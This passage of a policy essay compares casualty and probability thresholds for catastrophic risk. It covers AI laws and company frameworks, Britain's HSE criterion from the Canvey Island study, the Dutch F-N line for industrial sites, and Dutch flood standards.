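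Three months later, 65 of the respondents learned the result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers also narrowed considerably, perhaps partly through conformity, since the respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's result.

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents how their forecasts would change if a future trial found that LLMs helped novices more. If 5% of novices succeeded without LLMs and 25% succeeded with them, the median forecast of a large outbreak would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. These answers link a measured ability to a tail probability, as a backward derivation requires. If the risk rises in a straight line between the two points, AI would add 0.1 percentage points, the whole of the invented limit, once about 10% of novices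 succeeded with an LLM's help. The median respondent expected a success rate of 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. On these forecasts, the added risk would reach the limit shortly before 2030, though the spread of opinion makes this date very uncertain.

### Casualty levels in law and company policy

Legislators and AI companies have already chosen values of N*. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), calls a risk catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

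New York's RAISE Act uses the same level in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Both states began with a higher number. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the level at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the New York law set it at 100 deaths when the governor first signed it.

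Both laws refer to a "foreseeable and material risk" without giving a value of p*. A 1 in 100 yearly chance of 50 deaths is surely material and a 1 in a billion chance surely isn't, but a company can't tell from either law which probabilities in the wide range between them count as material.

Neither law forbids the release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes their own thresholds and safeguards, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. If a catastrophe happens, the developer must report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their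 claims. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that the state's law sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release.

A company that wrote p* into its framework would still have to keep to it by law, which also gives companies a reason to leave p* out. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and in New York a company that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations.

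OpenAI comes closest to a complete criterion. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI writes that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It gives no figure for an acceptable level. In practice it assigns models to tiers defined by their abilities. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

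OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the older policy that the company is now rewriting, has a much higher threshold. Harm counts as "severe" only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks would get enough attention.

The EU's Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, doesn't set a number of deaths and lets each company define its own risk tiers. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold has no figure for harm either. But SB 53 requires OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI to assess their models against the level of 50 people, regardless of their own policies.

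| Law or policy | Casualty or damage level | Tolerated probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | None | Published thresholds and risk assessments; a report within 15 days if the harm occurs |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | None | Similar duties; a report within 72 hours |
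| EU Code of Practice | No number | None | The company sets its own tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | None, though OpenAI estimates probabilities | No deployment above an unstated "acceptable" level |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None | Stronger safeguards at set levels of capability |

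The two state laws and both OpenAI policies define a severity but no tolerated probability, so each is an incomplete criterion. Nobody can derive a capability limit from N* alone, because almost any model adds some tiny probability of an event that kills more than 50 people.

Legislators would find it awkward to choose the missing number. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, found that the median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If the risk were the same every year, that would be nearly 4% a year, about forty times an annual limit of 1 in 1,000. The forecast covers more than the state laws do, including military systems and errors in critical infrastructure. Even so, if legislators adopted that limit for events of this size, the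 industry as a whole might already be on course to exceed it.

### On either side of the line

The main weakness of a single casualty level is that it ignores how far an event falls above or below it. Under the invented limit for epidemics that kill 100,000 people, a government would have to allow all three of these models:

- Model A adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,001 people.
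- Model B adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a billion people.
- Model C adds a 1 in 2 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 90,000 people.

A adds about 100 expected deaths a year, B a million and C 45,000. Yet A and B count as equally risky, and C counts as adding no risk.

This can lead a company to choose the wrong safeguards. An early-warning system that cut the death toll of model B's epidemic from a billion to ten million would save 990 million lives if the epidemic happened, but it would bring the model no closer to meeting the limit. A change that cut the death toll of model A's epidemic from 100,001 to 99,999 would save only two lives, but it would reduce the model's risk, as counted by the limit, to zero.

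The casualty thresholds in the two state laws have the same defect. They put a risk of 60 deaths in the same legal category as a risk of 60 million. Because they count casualties per incident, a series of separate attacks that each killed 40 people and injured nobody else would fall outside that category, however many attacks there were.

A stricter p* doesn't solve the problem, because no single probability suits events of very different sizes. Limiting the risk of an event that kills a billion people to one expected death a year would require a p* of 1 in a billion. For an epidemic that kills 100,000, the same p* would allow only 0.0001 expected deaths a year, which is far stricter than most people would want.

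### Several levels

Defenders of tail probabilities can reply by setting limits for more than one death toll. Suppose the government keeps its limit of 1 in 1,000 for epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths and adds limits of 1 in 10 for at least 1,000 deaths and 1 in 100,000 for at least ten million. Model A still passes. Model B now exceeds the limit for ten million deaths by a factor of 100, and model C exceeds the limit for 1,000 deaths by a factor of five.

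Forecasters can answer questions about several levels as easily as about one. The institute's 2026 survey also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the probability by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Such a catastrophe would kill about 800 million people, 16 million times as many as an event with 50 deaths, but the experts' forecast for the smaller event, 62%, is only about 12 to 60 times as high. A rule that set a limit only at 50 deaths would therefore miss most of the risk these experts foresee.

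With only three levels, the same limit applies to an epidemic that kills 100,000 people and one that kills 9 million. Adding levels in between makes these gaps smaller, and with enough levels the limits form an F-N line. The three limits above all lie on the line F(N) ≤ 100/N, which has a slope of k = 1. If the government wanted to be stricter about the largest epidemics, it could lower the limit for ten million deaths to 1 in 10 million, and the line between the upper two points would then have a slope of k = 2.

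Adding more levels removes part of the measure's original advantage. With a single limit at 100,000 deaths, analysts did not have to argue about the worst case, but a limit at ten million or a billion deaths requires them to estimate the probability of events with little or no historical record. The government must also decide how quickly the tolerated probability should fall as the number of deaths rises, which it did not have to do with only one level.

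## The British rule: fifty deaths, once in 5,000 years

Britain avoided that decision by setting its official limit at only one death toll. Under HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the risk from a major industrial site is intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is estimated to happen there more than once in 5,000 years. This figure came from a decision ministers had made about one place, not from a calculation based on the value of the lives at stake.

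### Canvey Island

In the 1970s, residents of Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, lived near several hazardous industrial installations, and oil companies planned to build more refineries nearby. A public inquiry considered whether to withdraw permission for one of them. According to an MP's account in Hansard (1978), the record of debates in Parliament, the inquiry recommended withdrawal and asked for an expert study of the total risk to residents. The government ordered the study and postponed the decision on the refinery. HSE began work in April 1976 and expected to finish by the end of the year, but took until April 1978.

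The MP called the study the first of its kind in the country, and *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard reference work, still describes it as Britain's most comprehensive hazard assessment outside the nuclear industry. According to *Risques inhérents aux différentes sources d'énergie*, an article from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, the existing plants posed an individual risk of death of 530 in a million a year, which improvements would reduce to 130 in a million. Even the lower figure is slightly above the limit of 1 in 10,000 (100 in a million) that HSE later set for members of the public.

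HSE wrote a second report, Parliament debated the findings, and ministers judged that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. The British limit is therefore based on what one government accepted in a place where homes and plants were already next to each other.

### Five hundred deaths become fifty

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk to individuals and to society. HSE published them in 1988, and the revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), has an appendix on other industries.

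In the appendix, HSE describes how a government advisory committee judged the risks of transporting dangerous goods. The committee started from a point in the second Canvey report, 500 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. It drew an F-N line through that point with a slope of 1, which made no allowance for aversion to large accidents. It drew another line a thousand times lower to mark negligible risk.

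In 2001 HSE attributed its own criterion to the same decision about Canvey, but put the death toll at 50 instead of 500, which makes the limit ten times stricter. The 500 in the older document is not a misprint, because HSE plotted a proposed benchmark for offshore platforms on the same line, at a frequency of 1 in 1,000 for an event that could kill 100 people. The benchmark is on that line only if the line also passes through 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000, since 100/1,000 and 500/5,000 both equal 0.1.

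HSE gave no reason for the change when it set out the new criterion. It may have made the change because the older limit applied to the risk to a local community, which at Canvey came from several installations. The 2001 limit applies to "a single major industrial activity", meaning everything that one company controls on one site, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. A community beside ten such sites could face ten times the limit without any site exceeding it.

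The committee also tried to set a limit for the whole country. It multiplied the risk per tonne of dangerous goods at Canvey by the total tonnage Britain handled. But it couldn't decide whether the result, or any other level, marked an intolerable national risk, so it used the figure only to identify risks that deserved closer study. The 2001 criterion sets no national limit either.

HSE warned that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for floods from a burst dam or crushes in a sports stadium. An epidemic that someone starts with an AI model's help is even less like an accident at a chemical plant, so anyone who applies the criterion to AI needs a separate argument for it.

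### Three bands of risk

HSE extended the nuclear industry's three bands (unacceptable, tolerable if ALARP, and broadly acceptable) to other risks from work. In the lowest band, it usually asks operators only to follow good practice and watch for changes.

The limits on individual risk to the public are the same as for nuclear power, and for workers the unacceptable band begins at 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". Most British industries keep risks well below them, and concern about disasters often matters more than individual risk in deciding whether an activity is unacceptable.

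Outright bans are rare. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because it vaporises easily, which made exposure very hard to control. HSE found very few bans that rested on public concern, and gives the example of a rule against employing people under 18 in certain work with lead.

Most decisions therefore fall in the ALARP band. Whatever its risk estimate, the operator must start with established good practice. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular for inspectors of major-hazard sites, then has the operator answer what more it can do to reduce the risks and why it has not done it. An operator who rejects a measure that looks reasonable has to prove that its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. For the highest risks, the circular mentions a cost-to-benefit ratio of ten to one, the same ratio that HSE's nuclear inspectors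 use.

Even with that ratio, an operator may have to spend little to prevent a rare disaster. If a site's only possible accident would kill 50 people and is expected once in 5,000 years, expected deaths are 0.01 a year. At HSE's current figure of £2,264,000 per death, eliminating the risk is worth about £22,600 a year. An operator who applies a ratio of ten would have to spend up to £226,000 a year, plus something for avoided damage and clean-up. If the only effective safeguard cost £1 million a year, the operator could refuse it under the ALARP test, and only the upper limit could then rule out the risk.

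### About fifty sites over the limit

In 1999 the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations required operators of the most hazardous sites to report how likely major accidents were and how many people outside the site they could harm. HSE used operators' information to estimate the societal risk around every site the regulations covered. O'Donnell's *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use* (2009) reports that about 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded the criterion. According to the programme for HSE's *Societal risk seminar* (2009), the estimates were made in 2001–2004 and about 55 sites were likely to need new policies.

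A site over the limit did not have to close. In its circular, HSE told inspectors not to enforce risk reduction where the only problem was societal risk. Operators were to make cheap improvements voluntarily, and larger ones could wait until old plant needed replacing. HSE also called the top band "uncomfortably high" instead of "intolerable". Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, think the lack of enforcement is the likely reason for the milder name, though they found that industry treated the two terms as equivalent.

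A site can also cross the limit without any change at the plant, because societal risk rises when more people move nearby. HSE bases its advice to local authorities about new buildings mainly on individual risk. It advises against most significant housing schemes where a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, and doesn't object on safety grounds below 1 in a million. The advice considers the people who would use the new development, but O'Donnell points out that it leaves out those who already live around the site. A council could therefore follow HSE's advice on every new estate and still let the population grow enough to put the site over the limit.

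The government consulted on this problem in 2007, and a large majority of respondents wanted planners and operators to take societal risk into account. The board that investigated the 2005 Buncefield oil depot explosion proposed the same for planning in *Recommendations on land use*. HSE ran trials in three local authority areas with seven major-hazard sites and planned to introduce a new system in 2010 or 2011. In 2018 Stanley and colleagues reported that there was still no agreement to use it in planning. The chemical industry had objected that strict criteria could disadvantage British companies against foreign competitors.

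### From a point to a line

An engineer who has to judge an accident that could kill ten people, or a thousand, gets no direct answer from the official criterion. The usual solution is to draw a line with a slope of 1 through the point:

C = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, so F(N) ≤ 0.01/N

On the British line, accidents with 1,000 or more deaths may occur at most once in 100,000 years. HSE's circular for inspectors used this line as the upper limit and placed the boundary of the broadly acceptable band a hundred times lower. The Dutch line for industrial sites has a slope of 2, so it falls much faster.

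| Deaths (N or more) | Upper limit, Canvey line described in 1992 | Upper limit, line through the 2001 point | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The boundary in the last column matches the advisory committee's line for negligible risk, so the lower limit did not change when the upper one became ten times stricter.

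Specialists disagree about whether to extend the point to other death tolls. In 2001 HSE referred readers to techniques for doing so but did not choose one. The circular assumed a slope of 1, relying on HSE's risk policy unit, but stated that Britain had adopted no criterion for societal risk except the point. O'Donnell, who worked on the project at HSE, called the point "indicative" and wrote that there were no widely agreed criteria. He nevertheless used it to anchor a set of sample lines that gave no extra weight to large accidents.

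Another objection applies to F-N lines of any slope. O'Donnell cites a 1997 paper in which Evans and Verlander argue that such lines do not work as a disutility function, a formula that scores how bad each possible outcome is and combines the scores. A line sets a separate limit for each size of accident. Suppose one site can have only one kind of accident, which would kill 50 people and has a frequency of 1 in 4,000 a year. The site fails, although its expected deaths are only 0.0125 a year. Another site that is exactly on the line for every death toll up to 1,000 passes, although its expected deaths are 0.075 a year, six times as many.

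O'Donnell thought that Hirst, an HSE specialist, had dealt with this objection, and his comparison of risk measures lists no significant disadvantage for F-N curves. An operator can reduce the problem by also calculating expected deaths. But the example shows that a site that passes the British line is not necessarily safer overall than one that fails it.

Companies have also applied the line inconsistently. Stanley and colleagues, who are industry consultants, found similar sites using risk targets sometimes orders of magnitude apart. One source of confusion is that the line limits the combined frequency of all accidents at a site, while engineers often assess one scenario at a time, such as an overfilled tank. The consultants suggest that an existing site start midway between the upper and lower lines, then divide by ten to leave room for other scenarios. For an accident that kills ten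 people, the upper line allows 1 in 1,000 a year, the midpoint is 1 in 10,000, and the target for a single scenario is 1 in 100,000.

### The risk integral

HSE also wanted a quick way to score a site with a single number. In *Numerical Risk Assessment and Land Use Planning* (Carter, Hirst and colleagues, 2001), members of its staff describe a "risk integral", which multiplies the height of the F-N curve at each N by N before adding up the results:

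RI = 1 × F(1) + 2 × F(2) + 3 × F(3) + …

Without the multipliers, the sum would equal expected deaths. The multipliers make an accident that kills n people count 1 + 2 + … + n times, or n(n + 1)/2. An accident with ten deaths counts 55 times and one with a hundred deaths counts 5,050 times, so the larger accident adds about 92 times as much to the score for ten times as many deaths.

HSE's later version for COMAH sites used a smaller weight. If f(N) is the frequency of accidents that kill exactly N people, the score is

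RI = Σ f(N) × N^a, with a of about 1.4

An accident that kills ten times as many people then counts about 25 times as much. A site with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing ten people has the same expected deaths, 0.01 a year, as a site with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing a thousand. The second site scores about six times as high as the first with the exponent of 1.4, and about 91 times as high with the earlier formula.

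The exponent was set above 1 to account for aversion to large accidents. Carter and colleagues wrote that the earlier formula included a "substantial allowance" for this aversion, which they considered appropriate for chemical sites near the public, and they cited earlier work by Hirst and Carter in support. The specific value of 1.4 has much less support, because neither their paper nor HSE's circular derives it from evidence about how much worse people consider a large disaster to be. The circular doesn't state the exponent, but 1.4 is consistent with the score of about 500,000 that it gives for the upper limit. With that exponent, a site that follows the 0.01/N line up to 1,000 deaths scores about 520,000 (in units of one in a million per year).

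HSE then stopped relying on the extra weight. HSE says in the circular that recent research had questioned it, and tells inspectors to base their judgements on expected deaths instead. O'Donnell also objects that exponents above 1 make the score depend more on the largest accidents, whose frequencies are the least certain, and that they can lead to inconsistent decisions if a developer splits a large scheme into smaller ones that each score low.

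The new boundary was 0.075 expected deaths a year. HSE got this from the line as well, by adding up the highest frequencies it allows for every death toll up to 1,000:

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) = 0.075

HSE drew an F-N line through a single tail probability, and its inspectors then derived a limit on expected deaths from that line.

### Current guidance

HSE has since withdrawn the circular, which its list of *Semi permanent circulars* shows as archived. HSE archives most circulars after six years, so the withdrawal does not necessarily mean that HSE has rejected the line.

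Industry and regulators have been writing a replacement since 2021 through the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum. In a presentation about it, *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*, Jim Neilson of HSE and the consultant Carolyn Nicholls stress that *Reducing risks, protecting people* explains how HSE regulates and is not guidance for industry, although companies often read it that way. Under the new guideline, operators combine all their major accident scenarios into one F-N curve and compare it with HSE's criteria. They then account for aversion to large accidents as a factor in the cost-benefit test for further safety measures.

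Chemical Industry Journal's *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming* reported that the draft guidance was out for consultation and was expected to be published later in 2026. It also reported that the regulator would expect operators to meet the guideline once it appeared. However, an operator needs a limit line to compare a whole F-N curve with, and the only criterion for societal risk that HSE has formally adopted is the point at 50 deaths.

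## The case for F-N lines that penalise large events: the Dutch rule

In the 1980s the Netherlands chose a complete F-N line with a slope of 2. For a single hazardous installation, such as a chemical plant or a filling station that sells liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), the line is

F(N) ≤ 10^-3/N^2 per year

An accident ten times larger therefore has to be a hundred times rarer.

| Deaths (N or more) | Highest frequency on the Dutch line | Expected deaths a year at a site on the line, if its only accident kills N |
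|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

Under a limit on expected deaths, the last column would have the same number in every row. The Dutch line allows a site that could kill 1,000 people only a hundredth of the expected deaths it allows a site that could kill ten.

Dutch nuclear rules look different but give the same line. They allow an accident that kills at least 10 people once in 100,000 years, and an accident with N times as many deaths has to be N^2 times rarer. The limit for 10 × N deaths is thus 10^-5/N^2. If n is the total number of deaths, then N is n/10, and the limit becomes

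10^-5/(n/10)^2 = 10^-3/n^2

### Why be stricter about large accidents?

An F-N line gives a company credit for making any disaster smaller, which a limit at a single casualty level does not. On a line with k = 2, an early-warning system that cut an epidemic's death toll from a billion to ten million would raise its permitted frequency by a factor of 10,000.

A slope above 1 also puts a ceiling on expected deaths, even if nobody can agree on the worst case. The highest frequencies on the British line add up to 0.075 expected deaths a year if the largest possible accident kills 1,000 people and to 0.14 if it kills a million, and the total keeps rising as the worst case grows. On the Dutch line the sum is

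10^-3 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = 0.0016

however large the worst accident may be. Analysts still have to show that a site's curve stays under the line at large N, which is hard. But if it does, a dispute over whether the worst accident would kill a million people or a billion hardly affects the total.

The argument for treating large accidents as disproportionately bad is that they do harm beyond the deaths. Jonkman and colleagues, in *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, write that one accident with many deaths can shock a nation, even though a vast number of small accidents can pass largely unnoticed. They cite psychological research finding that dread of catastrophe helps explain how people perceive risks, and a flood study in which people worried more about rare, very damaging floods than the average yearly damage would suggest.

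Supporters also point to social disruption. Dutch policy from 1989 accepted a proportionally smaller chance of large accidents because of their serious consequences for society, according to *Nuchter omgaan met risico's* (2003), a report from RIVM, the Dutch national institute for public health and the environment.

Large accidents can also destroy trust. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. According to *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (Ale, 2023), a history by a specialist who helped make the policy, the plant's Dutch part-owner insisted that such an accident was impossible in the Netherlands. Soon afterwards a similar explosion at the company's plant in Beek killed 14 people. Residents near other Dutch plants then had good reason to doubt what companies told them.

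### From filling stations to national policy

Officials in the province of Groningen's public works department were the first in the Netherlands to propose a policy on group risk, the Dutch term for societal risk, in 1977. This is according to *Veiligheid als deel van het geheel* (2011), a report by DEGAS, which advised the government on aviation safety. The line itself came out of a national argument about LPG.

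Before the oil crisis of 1973, oil exporters burned off unwanted propane and butane and did not charge buyers for them. Afterwards they made buyers pay for the whole barrel, so oil companies began selling these gases to motorists as liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). Applications for LPG filling stations rose sharply. In 1978 a tanker explosion at a Spanish campsite killed more than 200 people, and later that year a road tanker exploded at a Dutch filling station without killing anyone.

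The chief environmental inspector responded in 1978 with limits on building near LPG stations. They allowed no houses within 25 metres of the tank or filling point, at most two between 25 and 50 metres, eight between 50 and 100, and 15 between 100 and 150. These rules limited how many people one explosion could kill but did not depend on how likely an explosion was.

The government also commissioned the research organisation TNO to study the whole LPG chain, and TNO published the study in 1983. It used three measures: expected deaths, the probability that a person at a given place would be killed, and the probability that a certain number of people would be killed. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* reports that the two probabilities, but not expected deaths, became the basis of the legal criteria for industrial sites in 2004.

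If a committee preparing the LPG policy had compared alternatives on safety alone, doing nothing would often have won when it was an option. The committee could avoid this only by deciding that some remaining risk was acceptable. Its chairman asked whether the search for safer alternatives could stop at some point, and this led to general limits for individual and societal risk, which the government sent to parliament in February 1984. According to Jonkman and colleagues, the 10^-3/N^2 line was developed for LPG stations and later extended to all sites that European law classes as major hazards.

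The limits were expensive to apply. About 800 LPG stations had to be adapted, moved or closed, but the money ran out after 204. The environment ministry considered the problem solved and decided to close the department that dealt with it. It changed its mind after LPG explosions in Mexico City killed about 500 people and a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed more than 3,000, both in late 1984.

The ministry then applied the approach to other hazards in *Premises for Risk Management*, a policy document that appeared in draft in 1985 and in full with the first national environmental plan a few years later. Ale writes that the ministry did this because it wanted government agencies to measure risks in the same way and hoped to end long legal battles over individual permits. It also wanted a rule that reflected how the public judged major accidents, which was much more by the size of their consequences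 than by their probability. Outside the chemical industry, hardly anyone knew how large the actual risks were, so the ministry put off making the limits compulsory.

DEGAS points out that this went against the advice of the government's LPG advisory committee. In 1983 the committee had warned against assuming that a risk level found acceptable for LPG would also suit other industries. The new policy required the same limit for the same effect, whatever the source.

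### Why the slope is 2

Public dread is a reason for a slope above 1, but not for choosing 2 over 1.5 or 3. Dutch flood engineers later worked out a rule that does lead to 2, which TU Delft explains. The rule limits E + 3σ for the whole country, where E is the expected deaths per year from an activity and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the yearly number of deaths varies around E.

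An accident that kills N people and has a small yearly probability p causes pN expected deaths a year, with a standard deviation of about N√p. A 1 in 100 chance of one death and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a hundred deaths both give 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the standard deviation is 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second.

If the country has 1,000 independent sites with this accident, the standard deviation of the national total is N√(1,000p). For rare, large accidents it is so much bigger than E that E can be ignored. With a national limit of 3, the rule becomes

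3 × N√(1,000p) ≤ 3, so p ≤ 10^-3/N^2

which is the Dutch line. The slope is 2 because the probability is under a square root, and solving for it squares N.

The derivation explains the line's slope better than its height. The national limit of 3 is 100 multiplied by a "policy factor" of 0.03, which is supposed to reflect how voluntary a risk is and how much people benefit from it. For individual risk, the same engineers give factories and LPG stations a factor of 0.01. Using 0.01 here too would make the line nine times stricter. They seem to have picked 0.03 because it reproduces a line that already existed.

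### From a limit to a duty to explain

In 1991 the president of the Health Council of the Netherlands, which gives the government scientific advice, set up a committee to examine the new policy. The committee's second report, *Risk is more than just a number* (1996), objected that a few numerical limits often oversimplify a complex reality. If a site that exceeds a limit is automatically forbidden, the government has no formal way to consider the site's economic and social benefits. The committee wanted more varied standards, some stricter than the existing ones and some looser.

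The committee proposed using fixed limits only for routine problems. A problem is less routine the further its effects spread in space and time, the less certain the knowledge about it, and the more the activity matters to society. The committee thought that standard approaches could not work for the least routine problems, such as climate change. Catastrophic risk from AI rates high on all four factors, so the committee would probably have objected to a standard F-N line for it.

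It also doubted that deaths measure disruption. DEGAS quotes its opinion that F-N curves are "an inadequate reflection of a complex phenomenon such as social disruption", and supports this with figures on injuries. A fireworks explosion in the Dutch city of Enschede in 2000 killed 23 people and injured about forty times as many. A factory explosion in Toulouse the next year killed 30 and injured about 300 times as many. The two accidents would be close together on an F-N curve, which counts only deaths. This weakens the case for the steep slope, because if the slope is meant to reflect disruption, the curve should use a number that tracks it.

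The government later gave up on a hard limit for societal risk. The Ministerie van VROM's *Eindrapportage Evaluatie Groepsrisico* (2010), an evaluation for the environment ministry, reports that the fourth national environmental plan set out a duty to account for societal risk instead. When a 2004 decree made the limits on individual risk legally binding, the F-N line became an "orienting value". A local authority could allow a site to exceed the line but had to justify the decision. It also had to justify any increase in societal risk below the line. The courts gradually worked out what counted as a proper justification.

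Many authorities did this badly. Ministry inspectors found in 2009 that only 18% of 28 planning decisions and 38% of 13 environmental permits fully met the legal duties. They left out another 26 cases because the information was too poor to judge. Officials blamed the number of rules and the constant changes to them. The Ministerie van VROM reports that two advisory councils found the orienting value hard for administrators to use, partly because societal risk is a curve and cannot be drawn as a contour on a map. They also thought it unequal because it applied the same line to a filling station and a large chemical complex with many installations.

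Jonkman and colleagues note another weakness, that the calculated risks could vary by orders of magnitude with the model and the engineer's judgement. The government therefore prescribed a single model, which made sites easier to compare but left analysts little room to use their knowledge of a particular site. In 2010 the government's advisory council on hazardous substances said this had led to sham safety based on "ritual calculations".

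The Netherlands, the country best known for a steep F-N line, no longer uses it to judge chemical sites. The Environment and Planning Act, in force since 1 January 2024, dropped the orienting value. Local authorities now work with "attention areas", zones around a hazardous activity where people indoors may not be safe from a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud without extra protection. There, they must still consider the chance that ten or more people die, but they can do so by keeping homes and schools out or by requiring stronger buildings, and they have no F-N line for judging how much risk is too much. The safety rules for the Oostpolder industrial site (Provincie Groningen, 2025) likewise set protection goals and design requirements for hazardous plants.

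### Floods

Floods threaten far more Dutch lives than chemical plants do, yet for decades the country based its flood standards largely on cost-benefit analysis. Engineers looked for the level of protection that minimised the cost of dikes plus expected damage, counting each death as a fixed sum of money. After Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,100 people on the American Gulf Coast in 2005, the Dutch government said it would consider loss of life separately in its new standards. It commissioned a study of whether the two risk measures from industrial policy could be used for floods.

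A limit on individual risk guarantees everyone behind a dike a minimum level of safety, while a limit on societal risk guards against a single flood that kills thousands. Cost-benefit analysis shows whether further protection is worth the money.

Jonkman and colleagues made preliminary estimates of flood risk for every dike ring, an area enclosed by flood defences and high ground. The highest societal risk was in IJsselmonde, near Rotterdam, with a 1 in 4,000 yearly chance of a flood that would kill 1,341 people on average. That is about 0.34 expected deaths a year. IJsselmonde would stay under a line with k = 2 only if C were at least 150. That is 150,000 times the value of C in the industrial line, 0.001, which the Dutch applied even to filling stations.

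The slope also matters when several areas flood at once, as about ten of today's dike rings did in the disaster of 1953. Suppose that two rings each have a yearly probability p of a flood that kills N people. If they never flood together, N people die with probability 2p. If they always flood together, 2N people die with probability p. Expected deaths are 2pN in both cases, and a line with k = 1 needs C = 2pN to clear either curve. With k = 2, the line needs C = 2pN^2 if the rings flood separately and C = p(2N)^2 = 4pN^2 if they flood together. A regulator who assesses each ring separately would miss the doubling of C.

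TU Delft shows how to combine the three criteria by calculating the flood probability that each one allows and applying the strictest. In its example, a flood kills one in ten of the people exposed to it, and no one's yearly risk of death may exceed 1 in 100,000, so a flood may happen at most once in 10,000 years. The F-N line for a dike ring is 0.11/N^2. If a flood would kill ten people, the line allows one about every 900 years, so the limit on individual risk is stricter. If a flood would kill 1,000, the line allows only one in about 9 million years and is stricter than the individual limit.

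The government's advisers used the principles of this approach to derive new standards, which took effect in 2017. The standards are tolerable probabilities that a flood defence will fail. This is a form of backward derivation that produces a requirement engineers can check on a particular dike.

### The Dutch and British lines compared

HSE's official criterion is a single point at 50 deaths. This table's British figures for other death tolls come from the line usually drawn through that point, 0.01/N.

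| Deaths (N or more) | British upper limit | British "broadly acceptable" level | Dutch line | Dutch line stricter than British upper limit by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 times |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 times |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | 10,000 times |

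The British limit is always 10 × N times the Dutch limit. The factor of ten comes from the height of the lines, since C is 0.01 in Britain and 0.001 in the Netherlands, and the factor of N comes from the difference in slope. Above ten deaths, the Dutch line is even stricter than the level at which British regulators ask for little more than good practice.

Such a strict line can require spending that the deaths alone would not justify. Suppose a site's only possible accident would kill 1,000 people. Moving the site from the British limit to the Dutch one would prevent about 0.01 expected deaths a year, worth about £22,600 at HSE's value per death. If the change costs £1 million a year, supporters of the Dutch line must believe that avoiding the dread, disruption and loss of trust is worth more than forty times as much as saving the lives.

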